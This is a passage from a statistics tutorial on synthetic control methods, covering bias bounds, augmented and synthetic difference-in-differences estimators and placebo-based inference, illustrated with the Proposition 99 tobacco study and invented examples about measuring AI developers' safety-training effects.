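$$Y_{1t}-\sum_j w_jY_{jt} = \lambda_t\Big(\mu_1-\sum_j w_j\mu_j\Big) + \Big(\varepsilon_{1t}-\sum_j w_j\varepsilon_{jt}\Big).$$

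The gap can be close to zero either because the loadings match and the noise is small, or because the noise happens to cancel a mismatch in the loadings. *Why Synthetic Control estimators are biased and what to do about it* (2021) explains that an exact match with the wrong loadings requires the noise to cancel the mismatch in every period.

Noise is much less likely to produce a close fit despite the wrong loadings over a long history. Suppose the wrong loadings would leave a gap of 2 points every quarter, and the noise in the gap has a standard deviation of 2 points. The chance that noise brings the gap within 1 point of zero is about 24% in any one quarter, about 1 in 300 for four quarters in a row, and less than one in a trillion for twenty. A chance of 1 in 300 is still not very reassuring, because the software searches through many mixtures of donors for one that fits.

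### The bias bound

Abadie and colleagues derive an upper limit on the bias when the synthetic control matches the treated unit exactly. For any period after the event, the bias is at most

$$C(p)^{1/p}\;\frac{\bar\lambda^2 F}{\xi}\;J^{1/p}\;\max\left\{\frac{\bar m_p^{1/p}}{T_0^{\,1-1/p}},\;\frac{\bar\sigma}{\sqrt{T_0}}\right\}.$$

| Part | Meaning | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| $\bar\sigma$ | Size of the donors' noise | Rises with more noise |
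| $T_0$ | Periods before the event | Falls as the history gets longer |
| $J$ | Number of donors | Rises slowly with more donors |
| $F$ | Number of unobserved factors | Rises in proportion |
| $\bar\lambda$ | Limit on the size of any factor | Rises with its square |
| $\xi$ | How much the factors varied separately before the event | Falls as they vary more |

In the bound, $p$ is an even number for which the noise has a finite $p$-th moment (the average of its size raised to the power $p$). $\bar m_p$ is the largest such moment among the donors, and $C(p)$ depends only on $p$. If $p$ is 4, doubling the number of donors raises the bound by 19%.

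In a long history, the term with $\sqrt{T_0}$ usually matters most. Cutting California's 19 years to 5 would nearly double this term ($\sqrt{19/5} \approx 1.95$), while halving it requires a history four times as long. This is a problem for AI developers because their release histories are short.

If some factor never changed before the event, $\xi$ is zero and the bound is infinite. For example, if training models to reason at length began to affect safety scores only after the event, we could not tell from earlier data, however much we had, which donors would respond to it as the treated developer did.

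Nobody can compute the bound for a real study because the factors are unobserved, and the actual bias may be far smaller. The bound is more useful for identifying which studies are at risk of bias.

Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida (2024), in *Synthetic Controls in Action*, show the risk in simulations. They gave the treated unit no effect and made exactly one donor share its factor, so the ideal synthetic control puts all the weight on that donor. One run of each design gave these results:

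| Donors | Periods before the event | Weight on the right donor |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 20 | Close to 1 |
| 19 | 4 | 0.79 |
| 199 | 20 | 0.53 |
| 199 | 4 | 0 |

With four periods, the match before the event was perfect both times, and the errors afterwards were large. With 199 donors and 20 periods, the match was better than with 19 donors, but the later errors were much worse, because the weights overfit the noise in the early data.

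They also found that overfitting was minimal when the factors drifted far apart over time, since noise can't produce large, lasting differences in trend. So a developer whose safety scores had moved a lot, and differently from most rivals' scores, would be easier to match reliably than one whose scores had barely changed.

A short history can be enough under a different model of outcomes, in which each period's outcome depends only on the previous period's outcome and observed characteristics, plus new shocks. Abadie and colleagues prove that matching the last period alone then gives an unbiased estimate. This assumption might roughly describe a developer that builds each model from the last. But it fails if the developer already had unreleased methods in progress when the last model came out, which outsiders can't check.

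### A long history does not rescue a bad match

The bound assumes an exact match, which almost never occurs in real data. Abadie warns that if the match is bad, a large bias can remain however long the pre-event history is.

Ferman and Pinto (2019), in *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit*, study this case under the factor model. As the history gets longer, the weights settle down, but generally not on values that reproduce the treated unit's loadings. A small example shows why. One donor has exactly the right loadings. Without noise, a second donor would typically be 4 points away from the treated developer. Both have noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The weight on the right donor that minimises the expected squared gap is

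$$\frac{\sigma^2+D^2}{2\sigma^2+D^2} = \frac{4+16}{8+16} \approx 0.83,$$

where $D$ is the 4-point difference. The wrong donor keeps 17% of the weight even with an infinite history, because averaging two donors reduces the noise. If the wrong donor later drifts to 12 points away, the estimate is off by 2 points.

Accepting some mismatch to reduce noise makes sense if the aim is a good forecast. *Asymptotic Properties of the Synthetic Control Method* (2022) proves that, as the history grows, synthetic control reaches the minimum average squared prediction error but remains biased. But if an evaluator wants to credit a 3-point improvement to a safety method, a 2-point bias could account for most of it.

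A match can also be suspiciously good. If each developer's score has noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then the gap has noise of

$$1.5\sqrt{1+0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2} \approx 1.8 \text{ points}$$

even when the loadings match perfectly. The RMSPE should come out somewhat below this, since the software chose the weights to make it small. An RMSPE of 5 points would suggest a real mismatch, while 0.2 points over four quarters would suggest that the weights had fitted noise. A developer with repeat training runs can use them to estimate the 1.5.

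### A developer at the edge

Matching fails most visibly when the treated unit lies far outside the convex hull of the donors. For example, New Hampshire had the highest cigarette sales in the donor pool every year before Proposition 99, so no weighted average of other states could match it. Abadie and colleagues advise against using synthetic control when the fit is poor.

The first developer to adopt a new safety method is quite likely to be in this position. It may already have the lowest rate of harmful help because it invests more in safety. If it also has the most capable models, it will have an extreme value on any capability measure used as a predictor. Doudchenko and Imbens point out that it is hard to predict the units with the highest or lowest outcomes when the weights must sum to one and no constant term is allowed.

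Suppose the safest developer's models helped with 4% of harmful requests in every quarter before the event, the closest donor's models helped with 8%, and the other donors' models helped with more. Synthetic control puts all the weight on the closest donor. After the event, the safest developer's rate is 3% and the closest donor's is 6%. The estimated effect is −3 points, even though the safest developer's lead has shrunk from 4 points to 3.

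### Constants and penalties

The simplest remedy is to add a constant, $a$, to the counterfactual:

$$\hat Y^N_{1t} = a + \sum_{j=2}^{J+1} w_jY_{jt}.$$

As Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida note, this is equivalent to subtracting each unit's own pre-event average from all its outcomes and then computing ordinary synthetic control weights. The synthetic control then has to match only the treated unit's movements around its average. Ferman and Pinto show that this version can have much lower bias and variance than difference-in-differences.

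Adding a constant also gives the method more freedom to overfit. In one of Abadie and Vives-i-Bastida's simulations, the constant cut the RMSPE before the event from 0.23 to 0.14 but raised the error afterwards from 0.33 to 0.44. Dropping the restrictions on the weights as well gave a perfect match before the event and an error of 0.54 afterwards.

Adding a constant also assumes that the difference in levels would have lasted. In the invented case, $a$ is −4 points, so the counterfactual is 6 − 4 = 2%, and the method appears to have made the leader's models 1 point worse. A lasting 4-point lead isn't believable when rates are this low, because if the donor's rate had fallen to 3%, the counterfactual would have been −1%.

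Doudchenko and Imbens let the researcher drop any of the restrictions and rely on a penalty instead. They choose $a$ and the weights to minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T_0}\Big(Y_{1t}-a-\sum_j w_jY_{jt}\Big)^2+\kappa\left(\frac{1-m}{2}\sum_j w_j^2+m\sum_j|w_j|\right).$$

The number $\kappa$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $m$ divides it between two parts. The squared part discourages large weights, and the absolute-value part pushes small weights to exactly zero. If the weights must be non-negative and sum to one, their absolute values also sum to one, so the absolute-value part has no effect on which weights are chosen. The values of $\kappa$ and $m$ are chosen by treating each donor in turn as the treated unit and seeing which values predict best. With only a few donors, that choice would be unreliable.

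For California, this approach gave eight states positive weights that summed to 0.55 and added a constant of 18.5 packs. Doudchenko and Imbens consider results more credible when the constant is not too large and the weights sum to nearly one, so by their standard this comparison is less credible than the original.

Penalising weight on donors that are unlike the treated unit, as Abadie and Jérémy L'Hour do, can't bring a leading developer within reach.

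### Augmented synthetic control

*The Augmented Synthetic Control Method* (2018) keeps the ordinary weights and corrects for the gap they leave. The researcher first uses the donors to estimate how outcomes before the event predict an outcome after it. This regression gives a slope $\hat\eta_s$ for each earlier period $s$, and a penalty on squared slopes (ridge regression) keeps them from getting large. As *Causal Models for Longitudinal and Panel Data* (2023) sets it out, the counterfactual is

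$$\hat Y^N_{1t} = \sum_j w_jY_{jt} + \sum_{s=1}^{T_0}\hat\eta_s\Big(Y_{1s}-\sum_j w_jY_{js}\Big).$$

If the match is perfect, the second term is zero and augmentation changes nothing. If all the slopes are zero, the result is ordinary synthetic control. If the slopes are equal and sum to one, the result is the same as adding a constant without changing the weights. Augmentation usually lies between these last two cases, depending on how long differences between donors tend to last.

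In the invented case, slopes that sum to 0.6 would give a counterfactual of 6 + 0.6 × (4 − 8) = 3.6%. The table also includes a constant on the log-odds scale, which assumes that the ratio of the two developers' odds would have lasted:

| Estimator | Counterfactual | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary synthetic control | 6.0% | −3.0 points |
| With a constant | 2.0% | +1.0 |
| Augmented | 3.6% | −0.6 |
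| With a constant, in log-odds | 3.0% | 0.0 |

The same data are consistent with a large benefit, no effect or some harm, depending on what one assumes about the leader's old advantage. A larger test would not show which assumption is right. Disagreement this large between the estimators suggests that the donors can't provide a reliable counterfactual.

Augmentation extrapolates, so it can imply negative weights on some donors, and it can overfit under the factor model. Wang, Frauen and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Synthetic Control Method*, add that its estimates are unbounded, so a predicted rate can fall below zero. Their alternative also fits a prediction model to the donors, but uses it to adjust the weights until the model's weighted errors on the donors average zero. The weights stay non-negative and sum to one. They report better accuracy than earlier methods on simulated and real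 data. But the counterfactual is still a weighted average of donors, so it can't fall below the lowest donor's rate, and a leading developer may need one that does.

*Functional Synthetic Control Methods for Metric Space-Valued Outcomes* (2026) extends augmented synthetic control to outcomes that are whole curves. An AI evaluator might use it to study how the rate of harmful help changes over a long conversation, though measuring longer curves doesn't add more pre-event periods.

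### Synthetic difference-in-differences

*Synthetic Difference in Differences* (2018) weights both donors and periods. The donor weights minimise

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T_0}\Big(a+\sum_j w_jY_{jt}-Y_{1t}\Big)^2+\zeta^2T_0\sum_j w_j^2,$$

with non-negative weights that sum to one. *From Coverage to Consequences* (2025), a study of cuts to public health insurance in Tennessee, explains the two additions. The constant $a$ allows a permanent difference in level, and the penalty, whose strength is $\zeta$, spreads the weight over more donors. The researcher then chooses period weights $\ell_t$ that favour the earlier periods in which the donors' outcomes were most like their later ones. The estimate is a weighted version of difference-in-differences:

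$$\hat\tau = \Big(\bar Y_{1,\text{after}}-\sum_{t\le T_0}\ell_tY_{1t}\Big)-\sum_j w_j\Big(\bar Y_{j,\text{after}}-\sum_{t\le T_0}\ell_tY_{jt}\Big).$$

Weighting all donors and periods equally would give ordinary difference-in-differences, as *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) shows in a side-by-side comparison. Ordinary synthetic control does not subtract outcomes from earlier periods.

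In the new weights for California, Illinois rises from 0 to 0.09, Delaware from 0 to 0.07 and New Hampshire from 0.03 to 0.10. New Hampshire becomes more useful because the constant removes its very high level of sales, so only its trend has to match. The drawback is that a sceptic now has many more states to check.

The theory behind this estimator assumes many donors and many earlier periods. In *Small Samples and Short Panels*, Stewart, Hettinger and colleagues (2026) tested it and augmented synthetic control with far fewer of both. They simulated data resembling a survey of soda drinking in seven cities, with five periods before the event, one after it, no true effect and as few as six donors. The average bias of both estimators was almost always below a tenth of the outcome's standard deviation across units. Augmented synthetic control was generally less biased and less variable.

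The confidence intervals were less satisfactory. With one treated unit, synthetic difference-in-differences needed at least 25 donors before its 95% intervals contained the true effect about 95% of the time. The intervals for augmented synthetic control were too wide because their p-values can't fall below $1/T$, where $T$ is the total number of periods. With six periods, the minimum is 17%, so the test can never reject at the 5% level. Stewart and colleagues also found that the standard errors from a popular software package were far too small until they corrected its settings.

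An AI study with 15 rival developers and eight quarters of scores would fall in the range where the estimates may be reasonable but the intervals are not. Even the favorable results on bias come from data that Stewart and colleagues simulated with a factor model, so they apply to AI only if AI scores follow a similar pattern.

### Do AI scores follow a few shared factors?

Benchmark scores have a simple structure. In early work on observational scaling laws, Ruan and colleagues (2024) summarised models' results on standard benchmarks with a few components and used these to predict other abilities. The second component weighted mathematics and coding heavily.

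Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible scores. When they hid some scores and predicted them from the rest, two factors gave the most accurate predictions. The first factor is general capability, which raises scores on every benchmark. The second separates coding and long-document tasks from competition mathematics and web search. In subsets with no missing scores, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation among models, though these subsets covered only 4 to 13 benchmarks and 6 to 42 models.

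Their best method works in log-odds and had a median error of 4.6 points. In a harder test, they predicted the scores of 27 newly released models using only models released earlier. The typical median error was 9.2 points with one known score from the new model, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (2026) also uses a general-purpose AI model to predict a held-out model's scores from between 1 and 15 known ones.

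One could estimate the safety method's effect without donors by predicting the new model's safety score from its capability scores and subtracting the prediction from the actual score. But a prediction error of 2.6 to 4.8 points is too large for measuring a 3-point effect. The prediction would also be wrong if the safety method changed the capability scores.

More importantly, these studies compare models across benchmarks, while synthetic control compares developers over time. Two numbers may describe every model well even if those numbers change differently over time for each developer. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe a 2025 analysis by Burnham that found a general-capability factor plus a remainder specific to each developer. If that remainder changes over time in ways no other developer shares, no mixture of donors can match it.

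A shared trend can also make scores look more alike than they are. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed five benchmarks for 19 models and found that one factor explained 90% of the variation, and 77% after he removed each benchmark's trend over time. Much of the common movement therefore remains after accounting for later models being better, but a synthetic control can match the shared upward trend without matching the rest.

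### Do safety scores follow capability?

*Safetywashing* (2024) examined how strongly safety benchmarks correlate with general capability. When the correlation is high, a developer can improve its safety score just by building a more capable model. The paper's example of a better measure is calibration error, which is how far a model's stated confidence differs from how often it is right. The Brier score, a common alternative, also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it improves with capability.

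The newer evidence suggests this varies a lot between tests. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's data, a benchmark labelled "Safety" was among the five least connected to the general-capability factor, though still positively connected. Latif and colleagues' tests also suggest a weak connection, since their main grader found similar unsafe rates for Claude Sonnet 5 and a far less capable open model.

Synthetic control has a problem whether or not safety scores follow capability closely. If they do, developers' scores should move together and the match may be good. But if the treated developer's next release is also a larger jump in capability than the donors made, the estimated effect of the safety method will include the effect of that jump. If safety scores depend mainly on each developer's own choices, the donors' scores will share little movement with the treated developer's, and a close match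 over a few quarters is more likely to be luck.

Adding past capability scores to the predictors helps with the choice of donors, but it doesn't account for a jump in capability that coincides with the event. To check for one, the researcher should report the same synthetic control's gap in capability scores next to its gap in safety scores. If both gaps appear at the event, the safety result may be a by-product of a more capable model.

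### Do developers' responses stay fixed?

The loadings $\mu_j$ in the factor model have no time subscript, so the model assumes that a developer responds to each shared influence in the same way before and after the event. This is plausible for a US state over a decade, but less so for an AI developer, which may replace its training methods every year.

If the treated developer's loadings change by $\Delta$ for reasons unrelated to the event, the estimate is off by $\lambda_t\Delta$. Suppose a shared technique cuts the rate of harmful help by 10 points at full strength, and the treated developer had been getting 60% of this benefit. When it introduces the new safety method, it also adopts a better reasoning process and starts to get 80%. Its rate falls by a further 2 points, which the synthetic control estimate wrongly includes in the safety method's effect.

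No study in this literature seems to have measured whether developers' loadings are stable. Krakauer's results provide indirect evidence by showing how the relations between benchmarks have changed. On four benchmarks, one factor explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months and 64% among those released later, when reasoning models appeared. The groups contained only eight, seven and four models, so the last figure is very weak evidence. A narrower range of models can also lower the share by itself.

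When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a growing sample, the weights of the four benchmarks in the main factor barely changed. They changed more when he included a fifth, harder benchmark, mainly because of one model, DeepSeek V3. A test can therefore look stable because it doesn't measure the ability that is changing.

If a developer overhauled its training partway through its history, the earlier scores reflect loadings it no longer has. The researcher could drop those scores, but with 16 truly separate periods and an overhaul in the middle, keeping only the last eight would raise the $1/\sqrt{T_0}$ term by 41%. The period weights in synthetic difference-in-differences don't solve this, because they depend on when the donors changed, not on when the treated developer did. An outsider would at least need to list each developer's known overhauls and check that the synthetic control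 fits well before and after each one.

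## Run the placebo test across units

A synthetic control that tracked the treated unit closely before the event can drift away from it afterwards, even if the event had no effect. To judge an estimated effect, we need to know how large a gap the method tends to produce when nothing happened. The placebo test across units measures this by repeating the whole analysis on each donor.

### Why ordinary standard errors are too small

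Card and Krueger's standard errors reflect the uncertainty from sampling restaurants, but not the possibility that employment in New Jersey would have diverged from Pennsylvania's even without the minimum wage increase. Abadie and colleagues point out that the standard error would be zero with complete employment records, even though the comparison group might still fail to reproduce the counterfactual.

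AI benchmarks have the same problem. If a model helps with 40 of 500 harmful requests, its rate is 8% with a standard error of 1.2 points. Testing it on 50,000 requests would cut the standard error to about 0.1 points. But if the synthetic control's rate is 12% and the true counterfactual is 9%, the estimated reduction is still 3 points too large, however many requests the evaluator uses.

### The procedure

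Abadie and Gardeazabal ran an early placebo study on one region, Catalonia, which resembled the Basque Country but suffered much less terrorism. Abadie and colleagues extended the idea to every donor:

1. Pick a donor and pretend that the event happened to it, on the real date.
2. Build a synthetic control for it from the other units, with the same predictors and the same search for weights.
3. Record the gaps between the donor and its synthetic control, before and after the date.
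4. Divide its RMSPE after the date by its RMSPE before.
5. Repeat for every donor, and see where the treated unit ranks.

For unit $j$, the ratio is

$$r_j = \frac{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T-T_0}\sum_{t=T_0+1}^{T}\left(Y_{jt}-\hat Y^N_{jt}\right)^2}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{T_0}\sum_{t=1}^{T_0}\left(Y_{jt}-\hat Y^N_{jt}\right)^2}}.$$

The p-value is the share of all units, including the treated one, whose ratio is at least as large as the treated unit's:

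$$p = \frac{1}{J+1}\sum_{j=1}^{J+1}\mathbf{1}\{r_j \ge r_1\}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This share is a p-value in the strict sense only if every unit was equally likely to be treated.

We can run the test on the invented developers A, B, C and D, using the version of A whose early rates were 33, 29, 27 and 25. Each placebo's synthetic control here uses only the other two donors:

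| Developer | RMSPE before | RMSPE after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (treated) | 0.6 | 7.7 | 12.5 |
| B | 9.6 | 7.1 | 0.7 |
| C | 7.6 | 7.1 | 0.9 |
| D | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

A's gaps after the event barely stand out from B's and C's. But B has the highest rates and C the lowest, so no average of other developers could match either, and their gaps were just as large before the event. The ratio accounts for this, and A's is more than 13 times the next largest. The p-value is still 1/4 because there are only four units.

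### The result for Proposition 99

Abadie and colleagues report mean squared errors, the squares of the RMSPE. Before Proposition 99, California's was about 3 and the median among the 38 donors was about 6, so the method fitted most states well. New Hampshire had the largest error, at 3,437, because its sales were too high for any average of other states to match. Its sales typically differed from its synthetic control's by 59 packs per head.

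A large gap after 1988 in a state like New Hampshire says little about how unusual California's gap is. Abadie and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison after discarding the states that fitted much worse than California:

| Largest error allowed before 1989 | Donors left | California's gap compared with theirs |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 38 | Unusually large |
| 20 times California's | 34 | About the most unusual, especially from the mid-1990s |
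| 5 times | 29 | Clearly the most unusual in almost every year |
| 2 times | 19 | By far the most negative |

With 19 donors left, the chance that a state picked at random from the 20 would be the most extreme is 5%.

They also ranked all 39 states by the ratio of mean squared error after the law to mean squared error before it. California's ratio was about 130, the highest of any state, so $p = 1/39 = 0.026$. Its RMSPE ratio is the square root of 130, about 11. Both ratios give the same ranking and p-value, but a reader comparing studies needs to know which one each study reports. Some authors use the name RMSPE for the ratio of mean squared errors.

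California's first place is fairly robust, but the size of its lead depends on the software. CRAN's *tidysynth*, the guide to an R package, gives California a ratio of 124, followed by Georgia with 47. *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata*, a tutorial for another program, also gives California 124, but it gives Georgia 80 and Virginia 79. Virginia's ratio in R is only 10. Both programs fitted California equally well, but Stata fitted Virginia much better before 1989, with a mean squared error of 2.8 instead of 9.8. The difference probably comes from how thoroughly each program searched for the placebo states' weights. A researcher who fits the treated unit carefully but uses quick settings for the placebos will make the treated unit look more unusual than it is.

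Hainmueller and Diamond write in *Inference for Synthetic Control Estimators* that one or two of the 38 placebo states have ratios as extreme as California's. That would raise the p-value to 5% or 8%, which conflicts with their own 2010 paper and both of these re-runs.

### Ratio or cutoff

Using the ratio avoids having to choose a cutoff, which can affect the comparison. In the R version, Indiana's mean squared error after 1988 was 770, almost twice California's 392. Indiana's error before the law was 8 times California's, so a cutoff of 5 times California's error excludes it from the comparison and a cutoff of 20 times keeps it in. Indiana's ratio is only 31, well below California's, whichever cutoff is used.

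Firpo and Possebom (2018), in *Synthetic Control Method*, compared the two approaches in simulations with 20 units, 15 periods before the event and 10 after it. They tested at the 10% level, so a sound test should raise a false alarm 10% of the time. The detection rates are for an effect that grows by a quarter of a standard deviation each period:

| Test | False alarms | Effects detected |
|---|---|---|
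| Average gap, all donors | 10% | 36% |
| Average gap, cutoff of 5 | 13% | 56% |
| Ratio, all donors | 10% | 49% |
| Ratio, cutoff of 5 | 6% | 44% |

A cutoff helps a test that doesn't account for the fit before the event, but it also causes more false alarms. The ratio already accounts for the fit, so discarding donors only weakens it. These results support using the ratio with all donors as the main test and showing the gaps under one or two cutoffs as a check.

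The ratio can mislead when the history is short. Developer A's synthetic control matched its original early rates exactly, so with those rates the denominator is zero, and A would rank first even if its estimated effect were a tenth of a point. One remedy is to set a minimum denominator for every unit before the event, based on the noise between repeat training runs. With a minimum of 1.8 points, A's ratio is about 4, which is still the largest. The researcher should also publish the gaps, so readers can see whether a high ratio comes from a large effect or a suspiciously good fit.

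### One-sided or two-sided

Squaring the gaps removes their signs, so a state where sales rose far above its synthetic control weakens the evidence of an effect in California just as much as one where sales fell far below. If only a decrease matters, the researcher can set the positive gaps to zero. Abadie notes that this can make the test substantially more powerful, which is valuable with so few units.

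A one-sided test can still give a large p-value. Firpo and Possebom used one for the Basque Country because they were interested only in economic harm from terrorism. Their test divided the average gap after the event by its standard error, and the Basque Country ranked third of 17 regions, for a p-value of 18%. After they dropped three regions that fitted poorly, it ranked second of 14, for a p-value of 14%. They consider this reasonable grounds for rejecting the hypothesis of no effect in such a small sample. That seems generous, because a region picked at random would rank first or second about one time in seven.

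The researcher has to choose the direction of a one-sided test before seeing the results. In *synth2*, Yan and Chen (2023) describe software that reports left-sided, right-sided and two-sided p-values for each period. They suggest that if the estimates switch between positive and negative, the researcher may use the smallest of the three. This is a mistake because it doubles the false positive rate. With 20 units and no effect, the treated unit has a 5% chance of having the lowest gap and a 5% chance of having the highest, so picking the smallest p-value gives a false positive 10% of the time. Choosing the left-sided test because the estimates came out negative also doubles the rate.

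A two-sided test is often the better choice for a safety training method. A developer will expect the method to lower the rate of harmful help, but a one-sided test for a decrease cannot detect an increase.

### Whether the treated unit joins the placebo donor pools

When Abadie and colleagues ran the test on another state, they moved California into the donor pool. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025) follows the same convention, building each post's synthetic control from all the other posts, including treated ones. The logic is that if the event had no effect, the treated unit is as good a donor as any other, and including it means the test handles every unit in the same way.

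If the event did have an effect, the treated unit carries it into the placebos. In the invented example, adding A to the pools changes the ratios considerably:

| Developer | Ratio without A as a donor | Ratio with A as a donor |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.5 | 2.6 |

A is the closest match to B, so synthetic B now consists entirely of A. When A's rate drops after the event, B appears to get worse by comparison, although nothing happened to it. The same thing happens to D, whose synthetic control is now 74% A. A still ranks first here, but the inflated placebo ratios might keep a smaller effect from ranking first.

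These false gaps have the opposite sign to the real effect. A one-sided test ignores them, and Abadie notes that including the treated unit makes a one-sided test more powerful. The two-sided ratio includes them, which can make the treated unit's result look less unusual. It is simplest to run the test both ways and be cautious if the rank depends on the choice.

### From a p-value to an interval

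A p-value doesn't show which effect sizes are compatible with the data. Test inversion does, by running the placebo test on many possible effects. To test whether the effect was $c$ in every period, subtract $c$ from the treated unit's outcomes after the event. If $c$ is right, what remains is the outcome without the event, and it shouldn't look unusual beside the placebos. The interval contains every value that the test fails to reject at level $\alpha$:

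$$\{\,c : p(c) > \alpha\,\}.$$

We can work out a rough interval for California from the R version's figures. At the 5% level, the test rejects a value of $c$ only if California still ranks first, since second place gives 2/39, or 5.1%. California loses first place when its ratio falls to Georgia's 47.2. Its mean squared error before the law was 3.17, so this happens when the error after the law falls to 47.2 × 3.17 ≈ 150. If the average effect was −19 packs, the error of 392 consists of $19^2 = 361$ plus 31 for variation between years. The interval therefore contains every $c$ for which

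$$(c+19)^2 + 31 \le 150,$$

or about −30 to −8 packs a year. With the Stata tutorial's ratio of 80 for Georgia, it widens to about −34 to −4. The calculation holds the other states' ratios fixed, which is only right if California is not in their donor pools.

Both intervals exclude zero, but they assume a constant effect, and the estimated effect in California grew over time. Firpo and Possebom also invert the test for effects that grow steadily from zero, which would suit this case better.

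Hainmueller and Diamond describe another kind of interval, which doesn't depend on the number of donors. It puts a band around the counterfactual whose half-width is one of the absolute gaps from before the event. Sorted from smallest to largest, the gap to use is number

$$k = \lceil (T_0+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For California, a 90% band uses the 18th of 19 gaps. The band has the right coverage if the gaps before and after the event would have behaved alike without it. But the software chose the weights to make the early gaps small, and the band doesn't separately allow for uncertainty in the weights, so it may well be too narrow. It also needs a long history. With eight quarters, a 90% band would need the ninth-largest of eight gaps, and a 95% band requires at least 19 periods.

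### The smallest possible p-value

The treated unit always counts itself in the ranking, so the p-value can't be lower than $1/(J+1)$, however large the effect:

| Donors | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 15 | 6.3% |
| 19 | 5.0% |
| 38 | 2.6% |
| 99 | 1.0% |

A result at the 5% level therefore needs at least 19 donors, and one at the 1% level needs at least 99. With exactly 19, the treated unit must rank first, so a single donor with an unrelated shock can raise the p-value to 10%. A treated unit that ranks second can reach the 5% level only with at least 39 donors.

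Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, note that the Basque and German studies could not have reached significance at the 5% level, since each had 17 units. Some researchers avoid this limit by leaving the treated unit out of the count, so that ranking first gives a p-value of zero. This doesn't strengthen the evidence, because with 16 units and no effect, the treated unit still ranks first 6.3% of the time.

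Lei and Sudijono propose a finer test that compares the treated unit with two donors at a time. For each pair, the test builds synthetic controls for all three units from the remaining donors and checks whether the treated unit has the largest ratio. The p-value is the share of pairs for which it doesn't. With 15 donors there are 105 pairs, so the p-value moves in steps of about 1% instead of 6%. For Proposition 99, the p-value is 0.024, almost the same as before.

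The finer steps overstate what the test guarantees, because with 16 units and a 5% significance level, the proven limit on the false alarm rate is still 1/16, or 6.25%. Lei and Sudijono found false alarm rates below this limit in simulations based on real data, including subsets of 30 states from the cigarette data. It is unknown whether the test would do as well on AI safety scores.

In a study that compares rival developers, the lowest possible p-value will probably be high, because few developers build comparable models. If the study has 10 good donors and the treated developer ranks first, the p-value is 9%, and the evaluator should report it along with every placebo gap. A ratio of 12 for the treated developer is more persuasive when the next-highest ratio is 1 than when it is 11, although the p-value is 9% in both cases.

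Adding weaker donors to reach 19 would be a poor solution. A developer whose models are far less safe than everyone else's has a large error before the event, so its ratio will rarely be high. Nine such donors would lower the smallest possible p-value from 9% to 5% while adding almost no information. The California study has a mild version of this problem. Its p-value is 2.6% with all 38 donors, but 5% with only the 19 whose errors before the law were at most twice California's. Counting several models from each developer as separate donors has a similar problem, because one company's models probably share shocks.

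The floor matters less for other kinds of unit. A product may operate in dozens of regions, and a developer can often afford 19 small sibling runs without the new training method. At full scale, even one extra run may be too expensive, so the developer faces the same floor as an outsider.

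## Interpret the placebo result when the event was not random

California ranked first among 39 states, which gives a placebo p-value of 1/39, or 2.6%. This is the probability of a false alarm only if every state was equally likely to get the law. Suppose that Proposition 99 had no effect and that the test builds each state's synthetic control from all the other states. Each state's ratio would then be the same whichever state passed the law, and a fair lottery for the law would pick the state with the highest ratio one time in 39.

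There was no lottery, because Californians voted for the law. So what does the 2.6% mean?

### The rank as a benchmark

Abadie agrees that random assignment is improbable for events that affect whole states or countries. He defends the test as a comparison with a benchmark, which is how often we would get a result this extreme if we reassigned the event at random among these units. This comparison can be useful even if the event was not actually assigned at random. If the method often produced gaps as large as California's in states without the law, there would be little reason to credit the law for California's gap.

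A better benchmark would use each unit's real chance of having the event, but a single treated unit gives almost no information about those chances. It can even be hard to define the placebo event. In the German reunification study, for example, Abadie points out that it is unclear which country France would reunify with.

The placebo test keeps the observed outcomes fixed and varies only which unit is assumed to have had the event. He also explains why it doesn't rely on the more familiar approach of sampling from a larger population, since the Basque study already included every Spanish region.

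This is a reasonable defence of the ranking, but 2.6% is still not an error rate. Saying that there was only a 2.6% chance of such a result without an effect assumes that the treated unit was chosen by lottery.

Ferguson and Ross, in *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error*, use the placebos without assuming that the event was random. They assume instead that the method's error for the treated unit is no larger than its error for some chosen donor. A good early fit does not guarantee an accurate later prediction. For example, Virginia's synthetic control tracked its sales closely before 1989 but predicted them poorly in 2000, while another mixture of states fitted almost as well and predicted the 2000 sales exactly.

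In the simplest version of Ferguson and Ross's procedure, the plausible effects are the estimate plus or minus slightly more than the chosen donor's gap. California's estimate for 2000 is −26 packs. If the donor's gap were 15 packs, the plausible effects would run from about −41 to −11. The reader must then judge whether California was harder to predict than that donor. Ferguson and Ross use the procedure to broadly confirm the conclusions of several well-known studies, and present it as a complement to statistical tests.

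### How often a 5% test gives a false alarm

Critics of the placebo test ask how it would perform if history were repeated many times with new random shocks. A 5% test should give a false alarm in 5% of the runs without an effect. This requires that swapping the treated unit with a donor not change the joint distribution of their gaps.

Hahn and Shi (2017), in *Synthetic Control and Inference*, argue that synthetic control generally breaks this symmetry. Even with perfect weights, a unit's gap is its own noise minus a weighted average of its donors' noise. One state's synthetic control may use a single donor while another's uses five, so their gaps differ in typical size. Rescaling can correct the size, but the gaps' distributions still differ in shape unless the noise is normal.

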